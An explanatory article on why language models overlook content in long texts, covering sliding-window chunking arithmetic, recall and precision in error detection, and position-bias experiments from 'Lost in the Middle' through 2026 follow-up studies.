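# Why language models miss content in long inputs: sliding windows, position effects and low recall in error detection

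## What does it mean to feed a long text to a language model through a sliding window?

A sliding window is a common way to process a long text with a large language model, a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A program cuts the text into overlapping pieces, sends the model each piece separately and combines the results. People use this method to get a summary, an answer or a list of mistakes from a long contract, thesis or technical report, because models tend to handle long texts less reliably than short ones. The alternative is a whole-document call, which gives the model the entire text at once.

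A model that checks a long document can leave real errors unreported, either because it overlooked the relevant passage in its input or because that passage was outside the piece of text it received. Longer pieces make missing text less common, but they also give the model more text in which to overlook something.

### Tokens, attention and the context window

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English words become roughly one token, because English makes up so much of the training text. Words in other languages break into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The tokenizer, which splits the text, differs between model families, so the same report can have a different length in tokens for each of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, equates 200,000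 tokens with about 500 pages.

To write an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats. The context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can handle in one call, or request. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from the huge body of text used in training. The context window has to hold the answer as well as the input. For example, the specifications of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* divide a context window of 1,050,000 tokens into at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output.

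Attention is the mechanism that lets one token draw on others. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, explain it with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". When the model processes "it", it draws heavily on "chicken" and "road" and only a little on the other words. In simplified form, the result of attention at position i is a weighted sum:

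aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, over all j ≤ i

Here xⱼ is the list of numbers that represents token j, and αᵢⱼ is the weight that token j receives when the model processes token i. The model scores how similar token i is to each token up to and including itself, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Real models compute many such sums in parallel in each of dozens of layers.

Since the weights add up to 1, a larger weight on one token leaves less for the others, and one token among 40,000 may get very little. The sum also stops at position i, so the model processes page 5 without access to page 80. If the two pages contradict each other, the model can only compare them when it reaches page 80, or later while it writes its answer.

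### Cut, call, merge

A windowed pipeline has three steps. First a program cuts the text into windows, each of them one contiguous piece. Three numbers describe the cut: the window length W, the overlap O, which is the amount of text that two successive windows share, and the stride S, which is how far the window moves between calls:

S = W − O

(Some software libraries use the word "stride" for the overlap itself, so a published stride needs a second look.) For a text of T tokens, longer than one window, the number of windows is

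n = ceil((T − W)/S) + 1

where "ceil" means rounding up to the next whole number. The first window covers W tokens and leaves T − W. Each further window adds S new tokens, and a leftover scrap at the end still needs a window of its own.

Take a report of 40,000 tokens, about 100 pages, with W = 4,000 and O = 500. The stride is 3,500. Dividing the remaining 36,000 tokens by 3,500 gives 10.3, which rounds up to 11, and the first window makes 12. The last window starts after token 38,500 and holds only 1,500 tokens, unless the program moves it back to fill it up. Altogether the model reads 45,500 tokens, because it reads eleven overlaps of 500 tokens twice. A larger overlap raises the bill quickly:

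| Overlap O | Stride S | Windows | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 10 | 40,000 |
| 500 | 3,500 | 12 | 45,500 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 13 | 52,000 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 19 | 76,000 |

With an overlap of O = 500 tokens, any passage of up to 500 tokens sits whole inside at least one window, wherever the cuts fall. *From Text to Insight* (Schilling-Wilhelmi, Ríos-García and colleagues, 2024), a guide to extracting data from chemistry papers, reports that overlap gives better results in practice. It also notes that cutting at a fixed length can split a word in two. Cutting at full stops keeps words whole but breaks decimal numbers, which is worse in a chemistry paper. Overlap doesn't help when related passages are far apart. Chemists typically introduce an abbreviation at the beginning of a paper and use it many pages later, and no reasonable overlap is that long.

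The program also has to measure length in tokens. *ChunkRank* (Nautiyal, Bhatt and Nautiyal, 2026), which describes an open-source tool for windowed pipelines, reports a test that split 500 long documents under a limit of 6,000 tokens. Two widely used tools that count characters by default exceeded the limit in about 0.6% of the pieces, and the largest piece had 7,397 tokens. A character limit that keeps English text within 6,000 tokens allows about 20,000 tokens of Japanese.

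The program then calls the model once per window, with the same instructions and a different piece of text each time. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next unless the program passes notes along. Without such notes, the model in the 40,000-token example processes window 9 without any information from the calls on windows 1 to 8.

The merge step then combines the outputs. This looks simple for error checking, where the program pools the twelve lists of reported errors and deletes the duplicates that come from the overlaps. For a question with a single answer, the program has to choose between the windows' answers, and it can choose wrongly. Nautiyal and colleagues tested this on 100 trivia questions with Claude Haiku 4.5. Taking the answer from the first window that produced one gave 59 exact matches. Always choosing the best of the same candidates would have given 68, so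 for nine questions the model had found the right answer and the merge step discarded it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, call this source of error "aggregator noise". They separate it from "model noise", the confusion that grows with the length of the input, and from "task noise", which arises when one piece of the text depends on another.

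### Why cut a text that would fit?

In 2020, long texts had to be cut into pieces. OpenAI's GPT-3 had a context window of 2,048 tokens, and the 40,000-token report would have filled it almost twenty times. Several models now offer a window of a million tokens, and the same report would take up 4% of it. Many smaller models that people run on their own machines have windows between 512 and 32,000 tokens, so cutting is still the only option, as Nautiyal and colleagues point out. For models with million-token windows, cutting is optional, and people give three main reasons for doing it.

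Cost is the weakest reason to use windows for a text of this size. At the $8 per million input tokens listed for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the report costs 32 cents in one call and 36 cents in twelve windows, not counting the instructions, which the program has to send with every window. Windows do save money when a provider charges more for long inputs. OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra for the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens, so a text of 300,000 tokens costs $6.00 in one call and about $3.43 in windows of 4,000 tokens with an overlap of 500. The software developer Simon Willison, in *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, noted in March 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its surcharge for two of its models, while Google and OpenAI kept theirs. Windows can also save money if a search step picks out the relevant ones and the program sends only those. That helps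 with a question about one fact, but much less with error checking, where the mistake could be on any page.

A model's output limit matters when the answer is as long as the text. GPT-6 Astra and the model described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* can each write at most 128,000 tokens per call, so neither can return a corrected copy of a 300,000-token book in one call. The reasoning a model writes before it answers also counts toward this limit. A list of errors in a 100-page report is far below it.

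The remaining reason to split a text into windows is distrust of long inputs. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, and calls this "context rot". Willison credits the phrase to a Hacker News commenter who, in June 2025, saw the decline begin at around 100,000 tokens with Gemini 2.5. A few months earlier, Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool aider, had reported trouble starting at 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. Both figures are users' impressions of models now well over a year old, drawn from work on code and from conversations full of dead ends. They explain why people split texts, but they are poor evidence about how a 2026 model handles a clean report of 40,000 tokens.

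Nautiyal and colleagues compared sliding windows with whole-document input on questions whose answer appears in one place in a document of more than 8,000 tokens. On one set of 100 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 36 right with windows and 35 with the whole document. On another set of 100, it got 59 and 57 right. The windows used 2% more input tokens. A modest difference could go undetected in samples of 100 questions, but these results give no sign that splitting the document helps when it fits in the model's context window.

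### Other things that people call a sliding window

Some models use sliding-window attention, in which certain layers attend only to text within a fixed distance back, even within a single call. This is part of the model's design, so the user cannot change it by splitting the text differently.

In chat programs, "sliding window" has a different meaning. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the program may drop the oldest messages to make room, a scheme that Anthropic describes as "first in, first out". There is no merge step, so the dropped text is lost. Software can also drop the start of a document without telling the user. In January 2025 Willison gave 63,014 tokens of program files to a model built for a million tokens, and the answer described only the last file. The program that ran the model had a default limit of 2,048 tokens. To the user, this looked as if the model had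 overlooked almost everything.

### Recall, precision and F1

To measure how many errors a checker misses, researchers need to know how many the text contains, so they often plant the errors themselves. If a report contains 10 errors and a model flags 8, of which 5 are real, the model has missed 5.

Recall is the share of the real errors that the model finds: 5/10, or 50%. Precision is the share of the reported errors that are real: 5/8, or 62.5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one when they differ widely:

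F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 55.6%

Accuracy would be useless here because errors are rare. Teaching slides from Wellesley College describe a program meant to find passages about smell for literary scholars. If it labels every paragraph "not about smell", it is right 99.99% of the time but finds none of those passages.

Sliding windows can raise recall while lowering precision. If twelve calls find 7 of the 10 errors and each call also adds one false alarm, recall rises to 70%, but precision drops to 7/19, or 37%. F1 falls to 48%, below the 55.6% of the model that found fewer errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on who has to read the false alarms and how serious a missed error is.

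### Overlooked text and absent text

Suppose the 40,000-token report gives the number of patients in a trial as 312 near token 2,000 and as 321 near token 31,000. If the model processes the whole document in one call, both numbers are in its input. Each has its own term in attention's weighted sum, but the weights may be so small that the discrepancy has no effect on the answer. If the model fails to report the discrepancy, it has overlooked information that was in its input.

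With windows, the number 312 appears only in window 1 and the number 321 only in window 9. Neither looks wrong by itself, and even a flawless reader would miss the contradiction in all twelve calls because no call's computation includes both numbers. This is a cross-window dependency, in which two passages must be read together but fall in different windows. By contrast, window 9 contains everything needed to spot a spelling mistake near token 31,000, so a model that misses it there has overlooked it, and windowing is not the cause.

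Nautiyal and colleagues tested how much accuracy a model loses when it sees only part of a document at a time. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. The documents averaged about 1,300 tokens, too short for length to be much of a problem, and the researchers cut them into pieces of at most 256 tokens. The model answered 55.1% of 136 questions correctly with the whole document and 34.6% with the pieces. Part of the gap comes from the merge step, which could pick one piece's answer but not combine two. Windows of 4,000 tokens separate far fewer neighbouring facts, so the size of this loss does not carry over to the 40,000-token report, though the model still can't see text outside the current window.

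To test whether a model overlooks a passage in its input, an experimenter keeps the whole input in one call and changes only the passage's position. The 2023 paper "Lost in the Middle" used this kind of test.

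## What did the "Lost in the Middle" experiments show?

The lost-in-the-middle effect is named after *Lost in the Middle*, a paper by Liu, Lin and colleagues at Stanford, Berkeley and Samaya AI. In their experiments, several models answered questions best when the passage containing the answer was at the beginning or end of the input, and worst when it was in the middle. The paper first came out in July 2023, and the journal version followed in February 2024. The models they tested are long out of date, but later researchers still copy the design.

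### One answer among twenty passages

The main test used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. For each question, human annotators had marked a Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer. The researchers put a passage of up to 100 tokens from that paragraph into a list of 10, 20 or 30 passages. The rest were distractors, Wikipedia passages that a search program picked for their relevance to the question but that don't contain the answer. For "who got the first nobel prize in physics", the answer was in an article listing the physics laureates. One distractor came from an article on Asian Americans in science and also mentioned a physics prize.

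The researchers put all the passages into a single call, with the question at the end and an instruction to use only the search results. They counted an answer as correct if it contained any of the accepted answers. They then asked the same question again with the answer passage in a different place. Only the order changed, so any difference in accuracy came from position bias, a change in performance caused only by where the relevant content is.

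They also measured two baselines. With no passages at all, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from memory. With only the answer passage, it got 88.3% right. A model that used its whole input equally well would score about the same at every position. With 20 passages, four of the models scored as follows (in percent):

| Model | No passages | Answer 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Answer passage only |
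|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points when the answer moved from first place to tenth, and recovered about 9 of them when the answer came last. Plotted against the answer's position, accuracy forms a lopsided U. The model showed both primacy, better use of content at the beginning, and recency, better use of content at the end.

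When the answer was in the tenth or fifteenth passage, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored lower than it did from memory, with no passages. The gap was at most 2.3 points with 20 passages. With 30 passages, the version of the model with a larger context window fell to 50.5%, 5.5 points below its score from memory. The passages therefore made the model miss some questions it would otherwise have got right. One possible reason is that it was told to use only the search results, nearly all of which were on the topic but lacked the answer. None of the other three models fell below its score from memory at any position, though they also answered fewer questions correctly from memory and so had fewer to lose.

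The well-known U-shaped curve comes largely from GPT-3.5-Turbo. LongChat-13B's accuracy fell 16 points as the answer moved from first to fifteenth place but barely recovered at the end. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by only 4 to 5 points, within the 2 to 7 points that *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured on newer models when it repeated the 20-passage test in English.

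MPT-30B-Instruct answered 81.9% of the questions correctly when it had only the answer passage, and at most 56.3% when 19 other passages surrounded it. The extra passages lowered its accuracy by at least 25 points wherever the answer was placed, while changing the answer's position made a difference of less than 5 points. For explaining why a model misses things in a long text, the loss from extra passages is at least as important as the dip in the middle, and reordering the text would not remove it.

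### How much of the loss came from length?

In the July 2023 abstract, Liu and colleagues also wrote that performance "substantially decreases as the input context grows longer". The final abstract no longer has this sentence, and the detailed results are more mixed. These are the scores of GPT-3.5-Turbo in the version with a 16,000-token context window (the averages are over the positions tested):

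| Passages | Tokens, roughly | Answer first | Answer last | Worst position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 76.9 | 62.5 | 61.0 | 66.8 |
| 20 | 2,900 | 75.7 | 63.1 | 54.1 | 61.1 |
| 30 | 4,400 | 73.4 | 63.7 | 50.5 | 57.2 |

Tripling the input from 10 to 30 passages lowered the model's accuracy by 3.5 points when the answer was in the first passage and did not lower it when the answer was in the last. Accuracy at the worst position fell by 10.5 points. Length degradation, the loss of accuracy as the input grows wherever the relevant content is, was therefore small over this range, and most of the loss occurred when the answer was in the middle. The average across positions exaggerates the decline, because two of the three positions tested with 10 passages were at an edge, compared with two of the seven tested with 30. Going from one passage to ten lowered accuracy much more,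 by 12 points even when the answer came first.

### Objections that the researchers tested

Search engines list the best results first, so a model could have learned from its training data to favor the top of a list. The distractors were sorted by relevance, which might have strengthened this tendency. So the researchers shuffled them and told the models that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the answer was at the beginning and rose slightly when it was in the middle or at the end, but the U-shape remained.

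Some distractors might also have contained a reasonable answer that the annotators didn't list. For example, one question asked which American football team Robert Griffin III plays for. The official answer was that he had no team, but the Wikipedia copy used in the test listed him with the Baltimore Ravens. The results were similar on a subset of unambiguous questions.

All models were more accurate when the distractors were random Wikipedia passages, because the answer passage is then often easy to spot by the words it shares with the question. Their accuracy still depended on the position of the answer passage. GPT-4, the strongest model available at the time, was tested on a sample of 500 questions because running it on all of them would have cost more than $6,000. It was more accurate than the other models but also showed the U-shape.

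### Looking up a random identifier

To answer a question from a list of passages, a model has to find the right passage and then use it. Liu and colleagues built a second task that requires only the first step. The input was a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, which were long strings of digits and letters. The model received the first identifier of one pair and had to return the second. Memory could help a model in the question-answering test, but not here, because the identifiers were random. There were 500 examples at each length, and the longest inputs had about 15,000 tokens.

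Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the right pair was in the middle. With 300 pairs, the larger-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position. When LongChat-13B was given 140 pairs with the right one near the start, it tended to write code for looking up the identifier instead of giving the answer. Such a response counts as a miss, although the model may not have overlooked anything.

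Claude-1.3 could find one identifier among 300, but when it answered questions from 20 passages, it scored at least 16 points lower than when it was given only the passage with the answer. A model that passes a lookup test can therefore still do poorly at using a long input. Claude may have failed to recognise the right passage as relevant, rather than found it and failed to use it, because an identifier matches letter for letter, while a question and the passage that answers it may have few words in common.

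In both tasks the question came last, and these models attend only to earlier text, so they processed every passage without access to the question. Liu and colleagues therefore tried placing the question both before and after the material. In the identifier task this brought all the models to near-perfect scores, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's worst case rose from 45.6% to 100%. In the question-answering task accuracy rose slightly when the answer was at the very beginning and fell slightly otherwise.

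### Larger windows, other designs and untuned models

A larger context window didn't help when the input already fitted in the smaller one. With 10 or 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo and its larger-window version differed by at most 0.3 points at every position. Claude-1.3 and its 100,000-token version were just as close. In 2023, a larger context window did not mean that a model used the text in it better.

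The researchers also tested Flan-UL2 and Flan-T5-XXL, encoder-decoder models in which an encoder processes the input with attention running in both directions before a decoder writes the answer. Flan-UL2's accuracy varied by only 1.9 points across positions when the input stayed within 2,048 tokens, its maximum training length. On longer inputs, it also did worse when the relevant passage was in the middle. Liu and colleagues suggest that two-way attention helps a model compare the passages with one another. The evidence for this is thin, because MPT-30B-Instruct, which lacks two-way attention, varied by only 4 points with 10 passages, the length at which Flan-UL2 did so well.

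MPT-30B showed the U-shape even before instruction tuning, the additional training that makes a model follow instructions. This training was another suspected cause because its examples commonly put the instruction first, which might push a model to favour the beginning of its input. The gap between MPT-30B's best and worst positions was nearly 10 points before tuning and about 4 afterwards. Model size made more difference. Among Meta's Llama-2 models, the smallest, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), favoured only the end, while those with 13 and 70 billion showed the U-shape. Liu and colleagues think this is why earlier studies of much smaller models had not found any preference for the beginning.

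### Fifty search results instead of twenty

In the controlled test, exactly one passage always contained the answer. In practice, several of the results a search system returns may contain it, or none. Liu and colleagues also gave the models between 5 and 50 search results for each question. As the list grew, the results contained the answer to more of the questions, but the models' accuracy soon levelled off. Going from 20 to 50 results made the text two and a half times as long but raised accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3.

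The models evidently made little use of the additional results. Some of the gain may also have gone unmeasured, because a new passage can't raise the score on a question the model already answered correctly from memory. Liu and colleagues suggested moving the most relevant results closer to the start, or returning fewer results. That is sensible for a search system but of little use for checking a report, where nobody knows in advance which pages contain the mistakes.

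### How far the results reach

Only the order of the passages changed from run to run, so the experiments are strong evidence that position alone can determine whether a model uses a piece of text, but much weaker evidence about how well models find errors in long documents.

Every input came with a question, so the model knew what to look for. A model that checks a report has to find an unknown number of mistakes of unknown kinds, and any sentence could contain one. Each question also had one answer in one passage, so the test had no partial success to measure and did not penalize false alarms. The passages were independent of each other, whereas the later pages of a report rely on the earlier ones. The question-answering inputs were also short. Even 30 passages came to about 4,400 tokens, roughly a ninth of the 40,000-token report in the earlier example.

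The experiments put all the text into one call, so they can't show what a model loses when a program cuts the text into windows, or whether cutting would help. Twenty passages take up less than a single 4,000-token window, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy still fell 22 points within that length. If a long report were split into twelve windows, a model like that would still miss content in the middle of each one.

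The U-shape is less general than the paper's title suggests. *Lost but Not Only in the Middle* (Hutter, Rau and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test with 5 and 10 passages that tried every position instead of every fifth one. With five passages and distractors that resembled the answer passage, Llama-2-7B scored about 12% lower when the answer moved from first to last, while Mixtral, another openly available model, scored about 7% higher. On a different set of questions, Llama-2-7B did best when the answer was in the middle. With random distractors, the three larger models tested had no significant position bias.

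Liu and colleagues, however, had found that Llama-2-7B favoured the end of a list of 20 passages. The same model can apparently favour opposite ends depending on the length of the list, the distractors and the wording of the prompt. A position curve measured in one set-up is therefore a poor guide to where a model will miss content in another.

### When the answer needs several passages

A test with a single answer passage can't measure whether a model would notice a contradiction between two pages, such as the 312 and 321 patients in the earlier example. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (Baker, Raut and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to "multi-hop" questions, which need facts from two, three or four passages. It again used lists of 20 passages and varied the positions of the needed ones.

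On two-passage questions from a dataset called MuSiQue, a later version of GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the familiar U-shape. It scored 56.2% when the needed passages were 1st and 2nd, 41.2% when they were 10th and 11th, and 52.7% when they were 19th and 20th. When the passages were separated, in 10th and 15th place, accuracy was 38.2%, lower than with the pair in 10th and 11th place (41.2%) or in 15th and 16th (43.9%). The distance itself therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points. In the same comparison on HotpotQA, another dataset, accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower with separated passages for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 5 to 8 points lower for the much smaller MPT-7B. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, distance mattered less than the move from the edge to the middle. On four-passage questions from a third dataset, its accuracy stayed between 89% and 91% wherever the passages were.

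Baker and colleagues also tried two remedies. When GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy on the MuSiQue pairs rose by 2 to 3 points both at the top and in the middle, so the gap between them hardly changed. Replacing each passage with a summary made accuracy more even across positions, but only because it fell everywhere, most of all at the edges. The summaries presumably dropped facts needed to answer the questions. The study covered only 9 of the 190 possible placements of two passages and used models that were already dated.

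Other researchers disagree about how much the distance between relevant items matters. Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, spread about ten relevant items through inputs of roughly 32,000 tokens. When the task was to find table entries or Wikipedia passages, the models found fewer items the further apart the items were. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, used 18 passages, two of them needed, and found that spacing made little difference as long as both stayed in the same third of the list. In their tests, performance depended on the position of the passage that the model was more likely to overlook. If that also holds for contradictions, a model's chance of noticing that 312 and 321 conflict depends mainly on the position of whichever number is in the worse place.

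## Do the models of 2026 still lose the middle?

Large models barely lose the middle on the original test. In October 2026, Li and colleagues repeated its 20-passage design on eight newer models. The English score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 changed by only 2.1 percentage points with the position of the answer, compared with 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo. But in a different test from May 2026, some recent models lost 50 points or more when the relevant text moved from the end of the input to the middle. The two tests differ in what surrounds the relevant text and in how much the model has to work out.

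### The 20-passage test on newer models

Li and colleagues took 500 questions in each of four languages and put the passage with the answer in 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th place. The models ranged in size from Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion. The table shows the gap between the best and the worst position, in percentage points, for seven of the models. All of them answered without extended reasoning.

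| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that position bias shrinks as models grow. It clearly shrinks from the smallest model to the next, but the trend after that is weak. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4 have the same average gap, although DeepSeek-V4 has 200 times as many parameters.

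Gaps were somewhat larger outside English. The average across all eight models was 3.1 points in English, 4.0 in Chinese and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. A separate multiple-choice test, in which the researchers moved the correct answer between options A and D, produced much bigger differences. GPT-5.2's score varied by 3.6 points in English and by 20.8 in Chinese. Those inputs were too short to test whether models lose content in long texts, but the results show that a model that is steady in English can be sensitive to answer order in another language.

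The new test is easier than the old one in one respect, because Li and colleagues drew the 19 distractor passages at random. The 2023 models had also scored higher with random passages. Some of the improvement from 22 points to 2 may therefore come from easier distractors rather than better models.

The researchers also ran DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in thinking mode, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Accuracy varied less with position than it did without thinking. To find out why, they examined 65 questions on which thinking had improved DeepSeek-V3.2's results. Without thinking, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting passages in 25 of them, and in 18 it had cited supporting passages but not the most relevant one. The other 22 had no clear explanation. The researchers chose only questions on which thinking helped, so this analysis does not measure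 how often it hurt.

### How much of a 2-point gap is chance?

The gap between the best and worst of five scores can't be negative, so random variation tends to push it up. Even a model with no position bias would show some gap.

Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly wherever the passage is. With 500 questions, the standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. If the five scores came from five separate sets of questions, the best and worst would differ by 2.33 standard errors on average, or 4.2 points, which is twice GPT-5.2's gap in English.

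But Li and colleagues used the same 500 questions at every position. A hard question then lowers all five scores alike, and only answers that change with the position contribute to the gap. Let d be the share of questions that the model gets right at one position and wrong at another, purely by chance. The expected gap is then roughly

gap ≈ 2.33 × √(d / 1000)

where 1000 is twice the number of questions. If d is 5%, chance alone produces a gap of 1.6 points. If d is 8%, it produces 2.1 points, exactly the figure for GPT-5.2. So if reordering the passages flips one answer in twelve at random, the whole gap could be noise.

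Some of the difference between positions is probably real. Most of the models did slightly better when the answer was at the beginning or the end, and chance would be unlikely to produce the same pattern in so many models. Noise alone doesn't explain the result for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had a gap of 9.8 points in Spanish. Even with five separate sets of questions and an accuracy of 50%, where random variation is greatest, chance would produce a gap above 8.6 points only about one time in twenty.

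### A maths problem among other maths problems

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the position of the question itself. Their test, Context Rot Evaluation, places a school-level maths word problem either in the middle or at the end of a long input. The rest of the input is one of three kinds of filler: other maths problems with worked solutions, other maths problems without answers, or ordinary prose from Wikipedia and news articles. The inputs had about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens.

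They first tested five models, then four newer ones from the same Chinese companies. With the problem at the end of 64,000 tokens, the models solved between 82% and 100% of the problems. The table shows by how many points accuracy changed when the problem moved to the middle:

| Model | Worked solutions | Unanswered problems | Ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
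| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (newer) | −32 | −54 | – |
| GLM-5.1 (newer) | +2 | −50 | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 (newer) | +2 | −34 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (newer) | −4 | −18 | – |

MiMo-v2-Flash, a model from the phone maker Xiaomi, solved 96% of the problems placed at the end of the worked solutions and 8% of those in the middle. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost no accuracy in the middle of the worked solutions at any length. Among unanswered problems, however, all nine models lost accuracy in the middle. The four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points across the three lengths. At 64,000 tokens, the three that ran in thinking mode lost 18, 34 and 54 points, while GLM-5.1, which ran without it, lost 50. These results make it hard to accept, as a general rule, Li and colleagues' conclusion that thinking models are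 nearly immune to position bias.

Each score comes from only 50 problems, so its margin of error is up to 14 points either way. The 88-point drop is far outside that margin, but many of the smaller drops are not. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 76% of the problems placed in the middle of the unanswered ones in its first run, and 90% in a second run with different random choices.

The middle did not always get harder to use as the text grew, either. Among unanswered problems, MiMo-v2-Flash lost 76 points at 8,000 tokens, 20 at 32,000 and 94 at 64,000.

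### Did the models know which problem to solve?

In the 20-passage test, the question always came last, but a model given 500 maths problems without answers has to work out which one the user wants solved. When the target is at the end, its position identifies it, since people normally put their request last. When the target is in the middle, the model depends on whatever marks it, and Zhang and colleagues neither print the prompt nor describe the marking.

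Several of their results suggest that the models often solved the wrong problem. For the first five models, 76% of the wrong answers when the target was in the middle of the input matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems. When the target was at the end, 22% did, mostly by coincidence, because many of these problems have small whole numbers as answers. If 22% of the remaining errors in the middle also matched by coincidence, about 69% of all the middle errors were answers to a different problem (0.69 + 0.31 × 0.22 ≈ 0.76). This estimate is rough because a longer filler contains more answers to match by coincidence.

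Results with different types of filler support the same conclusion. Among worked solutions, the target is the only problem without a solution, so a careful reader can identify it even without a label. In ordinary prose, it is the only maths problem. At 64,000 tokens, four models lost at most 4 points among worked solutions but 18 to 50 among unanswered problems, where the target looks like the filler.

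Repeating the target also helped. When the researchers put it in the middle twice, Kimi k2.5's accuracy at 8,000 tokens rose from 40% to 92% and MiMo-v2-Flash's from 22% to 70%. A problem that appears twice stands out from problems that appear once. When they put one copy in the middle and another at the end, all nine models came within 4 points of their scores with the target only at the end. At 64,000 tokens, the copy at the end restored accuracy in only two of the four models tested this way, while Qwen 2.5-7B and GLM-4.7-FlashX stayed 10 and 12 points below their end-only scores.

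With the copy, the models could solve the problem amid all that filler. This doesn't explain why they failed without it, because the copy puts the target in a better place, repeats it and makes clear which problem to solve, all at once. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured interference from similar questions instead of an effect of position.

Ambiguity is probably not the whole explanation, though. A text of 64,000 tokens holds hundreds of short maths problems, and a model that had no way to recognise the target would almost never pick it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 82% of the targets in the middle, so the prompt must have contained some cue, which the better models used more reliably. Qwen 2.5-7B also did worse in the middle of ordinary prose, where there was no other problem to confuse with the target, losing 30 points at 64,000 tokens over two runs. This small, older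 model therefore shows a position effect even without the ambiguity.

A second set of tasks, multiple-choice science questions, gave weaker results. All nine models did worse when the question was in the middle of 8,000 tokens, by 6 to 40 points, but only Qwen 2.5-7B's loss was statistically significant. Three models also failed often when the question came last. MiMo-v2-Flash answered every question correctly when it was asked alone but only 54% at the end of a list of unanswered questions, so the similar questions lowered its accuracy even when the target question wasn't in the middle.

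### Longer inputs hurt even where position does not

By 2025, there was little evidence that position still mattered for ordinary retrieval. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma sells retrieval software, which finds the relevant parts of a collection of texts so that a model doesn't have to process all of it. The company therefore has a commercial interest in finding that long inputs make models unreliable, although it published its code.

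Chroma's main experiment was a "needle in a haystack" test, in which researchers hide one sentence, the needle, in a long text and ask the model about it. Chroma hid sentences in essays and research papers at eight input lengths and eleven positions, and made 194,480 model calls in total. Accuracy fell as the input grew but did not differ notably between the eleven positions.

Accuracy fell more steeply when the needle was less similar in meaning to the question. It also fell when the input contained distractors, which resembled the needle but did not answer the question. When the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave the best tip from a college professor and another gave the classmate's worst advice. Four distractors did more harm than one, and the effect grew with input length. This looks like a decline with length that similar text makes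 worse, with no special weakness in the middle.

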